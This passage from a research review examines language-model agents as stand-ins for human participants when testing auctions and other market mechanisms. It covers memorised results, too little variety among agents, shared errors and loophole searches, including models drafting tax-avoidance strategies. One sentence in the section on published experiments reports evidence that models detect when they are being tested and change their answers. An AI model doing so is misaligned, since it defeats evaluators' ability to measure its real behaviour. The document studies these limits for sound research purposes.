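GPT-5.4 mini was the only model whose prices moved steadily towards equilibrium as people's did. The GPT-5.4 traders mostly improved their offers by one cent at a time and waited for the gap to close, and rounds often reached the 300-turn limit before it did. A higher limit might have produced more trades. But Gode and Sunder's random traders captured nearly all the gains from trade in their markets, so the larger models' trouble here is unlikely to have come from being too rational.

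Struski and colleagues caution that they didn't design the experiment to measure the effect of model size. The two studies show that a more capable model can be a worse stand-in for people, but not that it usually is. Both studies told the models to maximise profit. A capable model told to imitate an ordinary laboratory subject might match people better. So might a model trained on human choices, such as Centaur, which other researchers built from a large collection of psychology experiments. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that the later stages of standard training can systematically push a model's answers away from those people give.

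*Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes similar trade, bargaining and auction experiments with newer models (GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5), but it studies economies made up of language models. The ordering result for GPT-4o therefore needs a new test before anyone relies on it for a current model.

### Published experiments in the training data

In a simulated online marketplace, Shah and colleagues report another match with human behaviour. When auctions ended at a fixed time, GPT-4o bidders placed the decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions. When late bids extended the auction, the bidders did so in two of 30. People showed the same difference between eBay, which had a fixed ending, and Amazon's early auctions, which did not.

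But economists published that comparison in 2002, and advice about last-minute bidding on eBay is widespread online. GPT-4o may have worked out that waiting helps bidders under a fixed ending, or it may have learned from its training data that eBay bidders wait. If it was recalling the pattern, the match is weak evidence of how well it would predict behaviour under a closing rule that nobody has tried.

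*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) points out that if some of the tested scenarios were in a model's training data, its score will overstate how well it does on others. This problem affects most tests that compare models with people. The paper cites a review of 53 such studies, only one of which used new scenarios and also had people predict the results.

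Language models can also match human results because they tend to produce effects in general. In a study of 156 psychology and management experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A model that produces an effect in nearly every experiment will agree with most published findings, even if they were not in its training data.

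Horton replies that models do more than repeat what they have read. According to the summary of his argument in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), their behaviour stays consistent when researchers change the details of a classic experiment. Exposure to a result also doesn't guarantee that models will reproduce it. Smith's 1962 market paper is among the best known in experimental economics, yet the 2026 models failed to reproduce its results.

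A tester can check directly whether a model recalls a published result. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave a model a paper's reference and main claim, but no data, asked for the effect size, and flagged the study as possibly contaminated if the answer was very close to the published figure. This test detects recall of the figure, but it could miss a model that recalls only the direction of the result.

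Rewording the instructions has a similar limit. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), which studied general knowledge tests, concludes that paraphrasing deals with word-for-word memory, but that detecting more diffuse memory requires new material. Capable models may also recognise an experiment however it is worded. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models can tell when someone is testing them, infer the purpose and change their answers.

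Changing the rules is a stronger test. Suppose the winner in the two-bidder benchmark pays the average of the two bids. If the rival bids a fraction k of their value, a bid of b wins with probability b/k, and the rival's losing bid averages b/2. The winner then pays 3b/4 on average, so the expected profit is (b/k)(v − 3b/4), which is largest at b = 2v/3. The equilibrium is therefore to bid two-thirds of value. A model that repeats the textbook answers will bid half its value or all of it.

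A model that bids two-thirds has passed a test of accuracy. Testing its fidelity also requires data on what people do under the altered rule, and there may be no published experiment that provides it. Hullman and colleagues describe a practical way to collect this data. The researcher lists every variation she cares about. For example, five numbers of bidders, four reserve prices, five payment rules and three descriptions make 300 auctions. She runs 60 of these, chosen at random, with people. She can then use 30 to find the instructions that make the model behave most like people, and the other 30 to measure how closely it matches them.

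Because she chose the auctions at random, the result is a fair estimate for all 300, even if the model has memorised some of them. The estimate doesn't apply to payment rules that weren't on the list.

### Correcting simulated data with a human sample

If the researcher has to recruit people anyway, she can use their bids to correct the model's as well as to grade it. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, explain the simplest version, called prediction-powered inference:

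corrected average = average of all simulated bids + (average human bid − average simulated bid in the same situations)

Suppose 10,000 simulated bids in a second-price auction average $46. The researcher pays 200 people to bid and has the model bid with the same 200 values. The people average $53 and the model $45, so the corrected average is 46 + (53 − 45) = $54. The correction removes the model's tendency to bid $8 less than people do. The result is $1 higher than the human average because the 200 people happened to get slightly low values, for which the model bid $1 less on average than in the full simulation.

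The method works even if the model is badly biased, provided that the human and simulated situations come from the same population and the model wasn't trained on those human answers. Its benefit depends on R², the share of the variation in human answers that the model predicts. With n people, the corrected estimate is about as precise as an estimate from n/(1 − R²) people alone. For example, 200 people give the precision of about 222 if R² is 0.10 and about 333 if it is 0.40. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) finds that such formulas work well unless there are fewer than about 20 human observations.

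So far, adding simulated responses to human data has brought only small gains. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones was worth at most 1,275 extra human decisions. In Wei and Zhu's tests on 83 survey questions, conventional statistical models trained on earlier data increased the effective sample size by 7–12%, and language models increased it by less.

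Auctions look more promising, because a bidder's value explains most of their bid. In one of the second-price experiments behind Shah and colleagues' benchmarks, a simple formula based on value accounted for 97% of the variation in bids. But a one-line script that bids each bidder's full value would achieve most of that accuracy. A language model is worth adding only if it predicts some of the variation in people's bids that their values don't explain.

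The correction also applies only to the auction format that the human data came from. GPT-4o mostly erred in the same direction as people in first-price auctions and in the opposite direction in second-price auctions, so a correction learned from one format could make the forecast for the other worse. To compare two formats, the designer needs human bids from both. To correct the revenue forecast, she also needs data from whole auctions, because revenue depends on the highest bids and correcting the average bid doesn't correct those. By then she may have enough human data to compare the formats without the model.

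## Too little variety among language-model participants

The highest bids in an auction depend on how much participants differ from one another, and language-model agents usually differ less than people do. A simulation may lack unusual participants, such as a bidder who misreads the rules. Agents that run on the same model can also all be wrong in the same direction, so a tester may learn little more from a thousand of them than from five.

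### Right on average, wrong on price

Suppose five people bid in a second-price auction, and the most each will pay is a random number between 0 and 1. Five random numbers divide that range into six gaps of equal average size, so the second-highest limit, which sets the price, averages 4/6, or 0.667. If a simulation gives all five bidders the average limit of 0.5, the price is 0.5, and the revenue forecast is 25% too low even though the average limit is right. Random limits between 0.25 and 0.75 would give an average price of 0.583.

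The same mistake can lead to a bad decision about the rules. In the simulation with identical bidders, a reserve price of 0.6 prevents every sale. With varied bidders, it prevents only 8% of sales, and higher prices in some of the remaining sales make up for the lost revenue, so average revenue stays at 0.667.

A tester can avoid part of this problem by drawing the values herself and assigning one to each agent, as Shah and colleagues did. The agents may still bid too similarly for a given value. The problem is worse when they have to decide for themselves what something is worth or which item to bid on.

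### How narrow the choices are

In the 11–20 money request game, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for one less than the other gets an extra 20. If everyone asks for 19, a player who switches to 18 gets 38, so predictable play is costly. In the symmetric equilibrium, players randomize over the requests from 15 to 20.

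*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of 108 people with 1,000 runs of the game by each of eight language models. The more advanced models' choices were both too high and too uniform, mostly 19 or 20, while people typically chose 17 and varied more. GPT-3.5's choices varied more than people's, but some of that variety came from misunderstanding the game. It often chose 12, 15 or 16 on the mistaken premise that these were the highest requests sure to make a profit.

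When language models play a game in which each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess, their guesses centre roughly where people's do but vary less. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, describe an earlier comparison in which GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human guesses, 33, 50 and 66, but chose the numbers between them much less often. They also reviewed 21 simulation studies. Fourteen compared average behaviour with a human benchmark, but only nine examined variety, and seven of those nine found less variety than among people.

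The most dramatic figure comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), who report in *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* that the variability of agents' responses was 20 to 300 times smaller than people's. They don't specify the statistic. If they mean variance, the typical distance from the average was about 4 to 17 times smaller. Their closest human comparison is a game in which a leader pays into a common fund and followers then decide how much to add. Across six versions, the agents' average contributions had a correlation of 0.915 with those of 120 people, so a tester who checked only the averages would have seen little sign of a problem.

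These studies used particular games, and the first two used models that are now old. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered test, found a similar pattern in survey answers. The simulated respondents' average answers put 22 questions in roughly the same order as people's did, with a correlation of 0.71, but the simulated respondents agreed with one another more than people did.

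Agents are also bad at being different when it pays. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a colour. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer, with each model paired with a copy of itself:

| Reward | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None for matching or differing | 14% | 58% |
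| For matching | 31% | 72% |
| For differing | 4% | 27% |

This lack of variety would distort a test of any market where participants want to avoid one another. Suppose a seller offers many equally good licences at once, each in its own second-price auction with no reserve. Two bidders each want one licence, worth $100 to them, and bid on only one. The seller earns $100 if they choose the same licence and nothing otherwise. If two people chose the same licence 4% of the time and two agents did so 27% of the time, the simulation would forecast average revenue of $27 instead of $4. These rates come from naming cities and won't carry over exactly to licences, but the example shows that too little variety can also make a forecast too high.

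### Missing rare participants

A simulation's participants can vary about as much as real people do and still not include the few who decide the outcome. Suppose each of 100 bank depositors withdraws their money once enough others have. One withdraws whatever happens, the next needs to see one withdrawal, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up withdrawing. If every simulated depositor has the average threshold of 49.5, nobody withdraws first, so there is no run.

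Changing a single depositor can have almost the same effect. If the depositor who withdraws after seeing one withdrawal is replaced by one who waits for two, the run stops after the first withdrawal. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published this model in 1978, using rioters instead of depositors.

Auctions are sensitive to rare types of bidder because the highest bids matter most. If each of 50 bidders has a 2% chance of bidding wildly too much, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The chance of at least two, which is enough to push up the price in a second-price auction, is 26%. In a simulation whose agents never bid this way, both chances are zero.

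Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, looked for types of people missing from language models' answers to a 44-question personality test. They gave eight models 1,144 invented personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, politics and hobbies, and compared the answers with those of 2,058 people. For each person, they checked whether any simulated respondent's answers were about as close to that person's as those of the nearest human neighbours. Between 6% and 80% of people had such a match, depending on the model. Most models' answers formed a few clusters near the centre of the human answers, with none at the extremes.

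Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 hardly helped. The invented personas were not a sample of the same population as the human respondents, which may explain some of the gap, and findings from a personality test may not apply to a market. But the result suggests that adding simulated participants won't necessarily add the missing types.

### Errors that all the agents share

Adding agents also does little to reduce an error they have in common. Suppose each agent's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation r. Each error then has a shared part with variance rσ² and an individual part with variance (1 − r)σ². Averaging over n agents shrinks only the individual part:

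variance of the average error = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n

With m independent agents the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent agents that would be as informative:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0.2, 10 agents are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, 100 to 4.8, and 1,000 to 4.98. The equivalent number never exceeds 1/r, which is 5, however many agents the tester adds.

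The usual margin of error doesn't account for this. Suppose each agent's bid is typically off by $10, with the same correlation of 0.2. The average of 1,000 bids is then typically off by about $4.50. The shared part of the error moves all the bids together, so the tester sees only the individual differences, and the standard formula gives an error of only $0.28. She needs human data to estimate the rest of the error.

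Estimates of r from other tasks are often well above 0.2. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated ratings by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Using several models helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families and found that their votes were worth two independent votes.

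The most detailed evidence comes from surveys. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, asked 16 models to predict how people had answered 961 questions. They count a model as worth 20 respondents, for example, if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of 20 people. The best model was worth 23 respondents. All 16 together would have been worth 207 if their errors had been unrelated, but they were worth only 25. When the best model was off by more than five percentage points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between two leading models is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

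Shared errors do less harm when they cancel out in a comparison. *Wrong Together* (2026) identifies a part of the error that is constant across countries and so cancels out when researchers compare two countries. An error that was the same under two auction formats would also cancel out. But a designer can't assume the error is the same under both, because how closely GPT-4o's errors matched people's depended on the auction format.

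### Which remedies restore human variety

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Gao and colleagues got about the same results at temperatures of 0.5 and 1. Ballestero and colleagues tried the highest temperature each model allowed. Agreement fell whether or not the models were rewarded for differing. This brought the models closer to people, but a clear gap remained. Ballestero and colleagues had to leave out three of the 16 models because they produced unintelligible answers at extreme settings.

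Randomness can also produce the right average price but the wrong pattern of winners. If a tester adds a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 to the 0.5 limit of each of the five identical bidders before every auction, the average price rises to the correct 0.667. But if real bidders' limits stay the same from one auction to the next, the bidder with the highest limit wins every time, whereas each simulated bidder wins about one auction in five. The simulation would therefore mislead a tester who wanted to know whether one buyer would come to dominate the market.

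Asking a model to randomise isn't reliable either. In one test from *Failure to Mix* (2025), batches of ten answers usually contained exactly one "1". Independent draws would give that result at most 39% of the time, whatever the probability of a "1".

Mixing models adds variety, but the variety comes from differences between the models rather than between the people they simulate. In Ballestero and colleagues' test with a reward for differing, pairing different models cut agreement from 27% to 8%, which was still twice the human rate. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran a simulated social network on four models. The model behind an agent explained 31.7% of the variation in how many comments its posts received, and the agent's persona explained 5.6%. Mixing models makes more sense when the real participants will also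 be AI agents.

Personas are meant to make models vary as people do. Gao and colleagues gave models the demographic details of 143 real participants, but the models' requests became no more varied. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that richer descriptions narrowed the range of behaviour, and that personas with only an age and gender predicted better than detailed customer profiles.

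Other personas produce plenty of variety but exaggerate the differences between people. In Xiao and colleagues' study, the models that followed their personas most closely turned them into caricatures. Personas assigned a high level of a trait differed from those assigned a low level by more than six standard deviations, while a difference of two is considered huge among people. A simulated bidder described as "aggressive" might likewise be far more aggressive than any real bidder.

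In *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider the lack of diversity solvable and recommend using much more information about each person. They cite a study that built 1,052 agents from long interviews. The agents predicted the interviewees' survey answers 85% as well as the interviewees' own answers from two weeks earlier did.

Researchers can also bring in human data by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on chosen examples. After Gao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the choices and reasons from the original money request experiment, its requests were statistically indistinguishable from people's. This was calibration rather than validation, because the model had been trained on the same results it was compared with. Centaur, the model trained on many psychology experiments, gave varied answers, but they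 still differed from people's.

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for a remedy in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, because they tested it on new people playing under new rules. They used a language model to turn records of people's past choices into short profiles of features, such as how strongly a person responds to payoffs, and gave these profiles to the simulated players. For the money request game, they built profiles from 596 versions of the game and tested them on 884 others. On their scale, 0 means no better than random choices and 100 means as close to the human results as another human sample would be. The model scored 12.2 without profiles, 73.5 with a single feature and 70.8 with all seven, so the extra features didn't improve the score.

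In a game about contributing to a common fund, the best single-feature profile raised the score from −1.0 to 65.5, while the best of three general-purpose persona collections reached 18.6. Profiles from one type of game worked less well in another and sometimes made predictions worse. The money request scores pool many versions of the game, so a model could predict the overall mix of requests correctly but assign them to the wrong versions. Na and colleagues suggest learning profiles from bids in one auction format and testing them in another, but they haven't tried it.

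Even good profiles can't represent people who aren't in the records. If one bidder in 200 behaves unusually, a set of 144 records, the number Na and colleagues had for one game, has nearly an even chance of containing no such bidder. For rare types, a tester may do better to script a few bidders, such as one who offers twice what a lot is worth to them or one who confuses two lots, and add them to the simulation one at a time. This shows whether the mechanism still works with such a bidder, but not how often one will appear.

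## When rankings of mechanisms survive a change of behaviour model

Adding bidders who behave oddly to a simulation tests how well one mechanism performs with them. Often, though, a designer only needs to know which of two mechanisms will do better. She can then hope that the simulation's errors cancel out, because a simulation that overestimates revenue by the same amount under both mechanisms still ranks them correctly.

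Suppose mechanism A would really raise T_A and mechanism B would raise T_B, and the simulation's errors are e_A and e_B. The simulated difference is

(T_A − T_B) + (e_A − e_B)

If A is really better, the simulation gets the ranking right as long as e_B − e_A is smaller than T_A − T_B.

Suppose mechanism A would raise 0.40 and mechanism B would raise 0.36. A simulation that overestimates both by 0.20 still ranks them correctly, even though its forecasts are at least 50% too high, while one that is right about A but overestimates B by 0.05 ranks them wrongly. The designer doesn't know the errors, but she may have reason to think that neither exceeds some bound. If she is right, the simulated ranking is correct whenever the two forecasts differ by more than twice that bound.

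### A reversal in the two-bidder benchmark

First-price and second-price auctions both raise 0.333 in the benchmark if bidders are risk-neutral and play the equilibrium. Because the formats tie, even a small departure from that behaviour determines which one raises more.

If bidders in the second-price auction bid 10% above their value, the seller collects 1.1 times the lower value, or 0.367 on average, so the second-price auction ranks first on revenue.

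Now suppose bidders are honest in the second-price auction but dislike risk. Economists often represent this by assuming that a profit of x is worth √x to the bidder, called constant relative risk aversion of 0.5. If the rival in a first-price auction bids two-thirds of their value, a bid of b wins with probability 1.5b. For a bidder with value v, the expected worth of that bid is 1.5b√(v − b), which is largest at b = 2v/3, so bidding two-thirds of value is an equilibrium. The seller collects two-thirds of the higher value, or 0.444 on average. Second-price revenue stays at 0.333, because honest bidding is best there regardless of attitude to risk.

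| Behaviour model | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, indifferent to risk | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 10% overbidding in second-price | 0.333 | 0.367 |
| Risk aversion of 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.333 |
| Both | 0.444 | 0.367 |

In the first-price auction, a bidder with value v and risk aversion r bids v/(2 − r). If second-price bidders overbid by a fraction x, the ranking flips where 1 + x = 2/(2 − r), the point at which the two formats raise the same expected revenue. With r at 0.5, second-price bidders would have to overbid by a third to match first-price revenue. If they overbid by 10%, the first-price auction raises more once r is above 0.18.

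Other rankings are much more robust to changes in behaviour. A reserve price of 0.5 raises second-price revenue from 0.333 to 0.417 if bidders bid their true values. It raises revenue from 0.367 to 0.456 if they all bid 10% too much, and from 0.300 to 0.372 if they all bid 10% too little. The reserve reduces revenue only if they bid less than two-thirds of their value.

### Two ways to process bids in a clock auction

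The clearest example from a realistic auction is d'Eon and colleagues' study of a small rule in spectrum sales. In each round of a clock auction, the auctioneer announces a price for each type of licence and bidders say how many they want. Prices rise when demand exceeds supply. To avoid leaving licences unsold, the auctioneer rejects any reduction that would take demand below supply. When several bidders want to cut back at once, the order in which the auctioneer processes their requests can therefore affect which reductions it accepts.

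In Canada's 3500 MHz auction, the auctioneer put the bidders in random order and processed each bidder's whole request in turn. The alternative is to split the requests into single licences and process those in random order. This makes all-or-nothing outcomes less likely, which seems like an improvement.

d'Eon and colleagues cut the auction down to two bidders and two products. One product is a single full licence, priced at $12 million. The other consists of four partial licences, each with 60% of the bandwidth. The game starts partway through, after both bidders have asked for three partial licences for two rounds and pushed their price from $7 million to $7.72 million. Bandwidth is now cheaper in the full licence, so each bidder is tempted to give up two partial licences and take the full one.

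If both bidders try this, they ask to drop four partial licences in total. Demand is six and supply is four, so the auctioneer can accept only two drops. If it processes whole requests, one bidder switches and the other keeps three partial licences. If it processes single-licence drops in random order, there is a two-in-three chance that each bidder drops one. In that case, neither has freed enough bidding rights to take the full licence, and it goes unsold.

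The researchers drew the bidders' values from a model based on an earlier Canadian auction. Each bidder had between one and seven equally likely sets of values, and knew its own set but not its rival's. Pairing 25 combinations of values with two rules gave 50 games.

The researchers looked for equilibria with two learning algorithms. For every situation a bidder can recognise, counterfactual regret minimisation keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done, and it favours the actions with the highest totals. Proximal policy optimisation trains a neural network in small steps. The researchers ran each algorithm ten times on each game, for a total of 1,000 runs. They then calculated the bidders' combined regret exactly, against every strategy in the reduced game. They discarded 24 runs in which it exceeded 0.1. It was zero in 904 of the remaining 976.

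For comparison, they also simulated short-sighted bidders, who ignore later rounds. The table shows which rule performed best. Welfare is the total value bidders get from the licences they win.

| Simulated bidders | Higher revenue | Longer auctions | Higher welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, short-sighted | Whole requests | No difference | Whole requests |
| Two, learned strategies, at least three sets of values | Single licences | Single licences | Whole requests |
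| Three, learned strategies | Whole requests | Whole requests | Whole requests |

Short-sighted bidders take the two-in-three gamble and often leave a licence unsold, which reduces the seller's revenue. Bidders who have learned the game avoid switching at the same time under the single-licence rule. In many games they keep bidding for longer instead, and prices rise. Short-sighted bidding was not an equilibrium in the games with seven sets of values, where combined regret ranged from 0.18 to 3.10.

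The second row shows only what the single-licence rule can do, because many of the games had several equilibria. The difference also disappeared in most games when bidders knew each other's values exactly.

The revenue ranking reverses again with three bidders, although the bidders still learned their strategies. This time the environment had changed, with an extra bidder, a fifth partial licence and price steps of 20% instead of 5%. d'Eon and colleagues suggest that processing whole requests lets all three bidders try to switch safely, which allows more competition in the next round. The evidence is weaker here because they could calculate regret for only 46 of the 100 runs in this comparison.

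A seller who cares about revenue therefore can't choose between the rules without knowing how sophisticated the bidders are and how many will turn up. The choice is easier for welfare, because processing whole requests did better in all three rows.

### Rankings across six bidding programs

Rawat's experiments also include one ranking that changes with the behaviour model and one that holds across models. The table compares how much revenue changes with the auction format and with having four bidders instead of two, each as a share of average revenue. LinUCB and Thompson sampling are contextual bandits, and the last two are budget-pacing programs.

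| Bidding program | First-price revenue relative to second-price | Gain from two extra bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, constant values | +0.8% | 21% |
| Q-learning, varying values | −11.0% | 24% |
| LinUCB | −19.0% | 57% |
| Thompson sampling | −8.7% | 21% |
| Multiplicative pacing | +9.0% | 54% |
| Feedback-controlled pacing | +28.7% | 37% |

Revenue rose with the number of bidders under every bidding program, but which auction format earned more depended on the program. The change in ranking may be partly due to differences in the market rather than in the programs, because the pacing programs had budgets and drew their values from a different distribution. The ranking can also depend on when the tester measures revenue. With Q-learning and varying values, second-price auctions earned more in the last 1,000 rounds, but over all 100,000 rounds the formats' revenues were statistically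 indistinguishable.

Even a proven ranking depends on its behaviour model. Roger Myerson showed in 1981 that, under standard assumptions, no auction raises more from rational bidders than a second-price auction with the right reserve price. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) proves that this no longer holds when the bidders are learning programs of a certain class. The runner-up ends up bidding less than its true value, and the runner-up's bid sets the price in a second-price auction.

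### Planning a robustness check

A designer can test a ranking by running the comparison under several behaviour models. She should choose the models before seeing any results, because it is otherwise too easy to keep only those that agree, and the benchmark shows that a plausible model can be found that favours either format. The models should include bidders who ignore the change of rules, bidders who respond to it fully, and bidders who make any mistakes that people are known to make. She can also include language-model agents, since some have ranked auction formats by difficulty much as people do, but several of them may add little more than one because they share errors.

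She then reports the ranking under every model and the point at which it flips. The flip point is more useful than a list of wins because she can compare it with data. In laboratory second-price auctions, for example, bids averaged about 8% above value, far below the 33% needed for the second-price auction to outrank the first-price auction when risk aversion is 0.5.

If the models still disagree, she can choose the format that would lose her less revenue if it turned out to be the wrong choice. In the benchmark this is first-price, which raises at most 0.033 less than second-price, while second-price can raise 0.111 less than first-price. Comparing worst-case revenue doesn't help there, because the minimum is 0.333 for both formats. She could also weight the models by how likely she thinks they are. With equal weights on the four rows, first-price averages 0.389 and second-price 0.350. If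 she split the remaining weight evenly, she would have to put about 65% on overbidding for second-price to average more.

*A simulation framework for measuring robustness of incentive mechanisms* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) applied a similar idea to online marketplaces where buyers rate sellers, comparing four ways of rewarding honest ratings. Side payments reward buyers according to how their ratings compare with other people's, and a second version does this on the smallest possible budget. A credibility scheme asks both buyer and seller to report on each sale and suspends both if they disagree. A trust network gives reputable buyers better offers.

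For each scheme, the researchers started with honest buyers and added attackers one at a time. The honest buyers could switch to the attackers' strategy if it gave them a higher payoff. The scheme's score was the largest share of attackers at which these buyers stayed honest in all 50 repetitions.

They first checked the method on games with known answers. Suppose two people each get 1 if both go left, 0.5 if both go right, and nothing otherwise. If a share R of the population always goes right, going left earns 1 − R on average and going right earns 0.5R, so left is better until R reaches two-thirds. The simulated score approached two-thirds as the population grew.

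| Attack | Most robust | Least robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | All four equal | All four equal |
| Always reporting the opposite | Trust network | Cheaper side payments |
| False ratings, then a new identity | Both side-payment schemes | Credibility scheme |
| A group marking down good sellers | Credibility scheme | Trust network |

A tester who tried only the second attack would have picked the trust network. That network did worst against an organised group, because the attackers vouched for one another and became reputable. The credibility scheme failed against attackers who escaped suspension by coming back under new names. The choice of mechanism therefore depends on which attacks a marketplace expects. A marketplace that verifies identities, for example, is less exposed to the third attack. But Liu and colleagues tested one attack at a time, and a real marketplace may face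 several at once.

### Agreement among models with the same blind spot

Even if every model on the list ranks the same mechanism first, the designer may have learned little. Suppose she initially considers two mechanisms equally likely to be better, and each model ranks the better one first 80% of the time. When five models agree, the chance that they are right is 99.9% if their errors are independent, but only 80%, the same as for a single model, if they always err together.

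Since 1966, when the biologist Richard Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", philosophers of science have argued about whether agreement between models supports their shared result. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, defend varying a model's assumptions because economists usually can't tell in advance which simplifications do harm. Margherita Harris replies in *The epistemic value of independent lies* that the independence their argument needs is unattainable. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts that criticism but argues that agreement can still add some support. High confidence would require showing that every false assumption is independent.

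The reserve price of 0.5 did well in the benchmark whether bidders bid too much or too little, but each model assumed that they bid a fixed fraction of their value. In Rawat's experiments with Thompson sampling, where bidders learned what to bid, a reserve of 0.3 reduced revenue by about 19%. Similarly, d'Eon and colleagues' two algorithms both searched for equilibria, so their agreement is good evidence about what the equilibria are, but not about whether real bidders will play them.

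The best check on a ranking is to vary the assumption that all the models share, preferably using data. *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms* (Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman, 2020) did this for New Haven, Connecticut, which assigned school places by rules close to Boston's old ones. One advantage of those rules over deferred acceptance is that a family that only slightly prefers a popular school has a reason to leave it to families who care more. But this works well only if families know their chances of admission, and several earlier studies had assumed that most or all of them did.

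Kapor and colleagues surveyed 417 households and found that families' estimates of their admission chances were off by 37 percentage points on average. Using the measured beliefs, they calculated that switching to deferred acceptance would benefit the average family as much as cutting 3.9 miles from each school trip. When they assumed accurate beliefs, the same switch appeared to leave families worse off by the equivalent of 1.8 miles. Additional models that assumed accurate beliefs might well have all ranked the wrong mechanism first.

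## Automated search for loopholes before launch

The attackers in the ratings marketplaces followed strategies that the researchers had written in advance. A tester can also have a program search for attacks. The goal is then to find the most damaging strategy, even if few participants would think of it, whereas a forecast requires simulated participants who behave as real ones typically will.

### The parts of a search

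A search needs the rules, a set of possible actions, a payoff formula, a method for finding strategies with high payoffs, and a judge. The judge, a person or a program, decides whether a profitable strategy is an exploit, which depends on what the seller wanted the rules to achieve, and the payoff formula doesn't include that. In the two-bidder first-price benchmark, a bidder whose rival bids full value gains 0.083 on average by bidding half her value instead of all of it, which is good bidding. If the rules let her submit a ladder of bids and withdraw the high ones, she gains 0.125 over her equilibrium profit, and most sellers would call that an exploit.

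Manipulation is easy to identify in voting, because any insincere ballot that gets a voter a better result counts. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, trained over 100,000 neural networks to manipulate eight voting methods. The Borda count, which gives candidates more points the higher a voter ranks them, was easy to manipulate even with limited information about the other voters. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, was much harder for the networks to manipulate, although a voter with full information could gain quite a lot by doing so. Designers can therefore use a search to compare mechanisms by how hard their exploits are to find, as well as by how much participants gain from them.

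For most rules, the researcher has to decide what counts as an exploit. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulated lawsuits and scored each side partly on how much it raised its opponent's costs and pushed for a settlement when its case was weak. The programs playing each side found harmful sequences of valid legal moves, but Badhe had chosen in advance which kinds of harm the score would count.

### Tax rules written as code

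In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) translated a small set of tax and company laws into code by hand. A simulated multinational with an American parent company could set up subsidiaries, license a patent to them and transfer its ownership once. A program searched for structures that left the company with the most profit after tax.

To find loopholes, the researchers compared structures that did the same business, selling in the same four countries. Under ideal rules, these structures would all keep roughly the same profit, but their profits fell into distinct levels. Structures in the most profitable group used two provisions of Dutch law about 2.9 times each on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.6 times in the other groups. The search had rediscovered the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that companies used from about 2000 to 2020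 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

This is a success for the method, but the researchers had picked that scheme as their example, so the program didn't have to identify which of a country's thousands of laws mattered. They found that larger language models were still not good enough at translating laws into code, which they call the main bottleneck. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) found that language models were useful for drafting formal versions of US tax rules, but that the formal rules detected inconsistencies more reliably than the models did.

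### Tax strategies in plain language

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) gave language models the text of the law directly, without translating it first. For each of 36 known tax schemes, they supplied the relevant laws, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, but not the scheme. Two models from 2024, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each wrote one strategy per case. A tax expert gave 18 of the 72 strategies the top grade, meaning that they would work. One of the 18, which moved gains and losses between members of an investment fund, appears to be new.

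The models were worse at recognising strategies that would fail. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of the 36 known schemes so that the scheme would no longer work, then asked newer models whether the altered version was at least legally arguable. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20 of the broken schemes, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14, and o3 accepted 12. When these models graded the generated strategies, their grades had a rank correlation of only 0.30 to 0.48 with the expert's.

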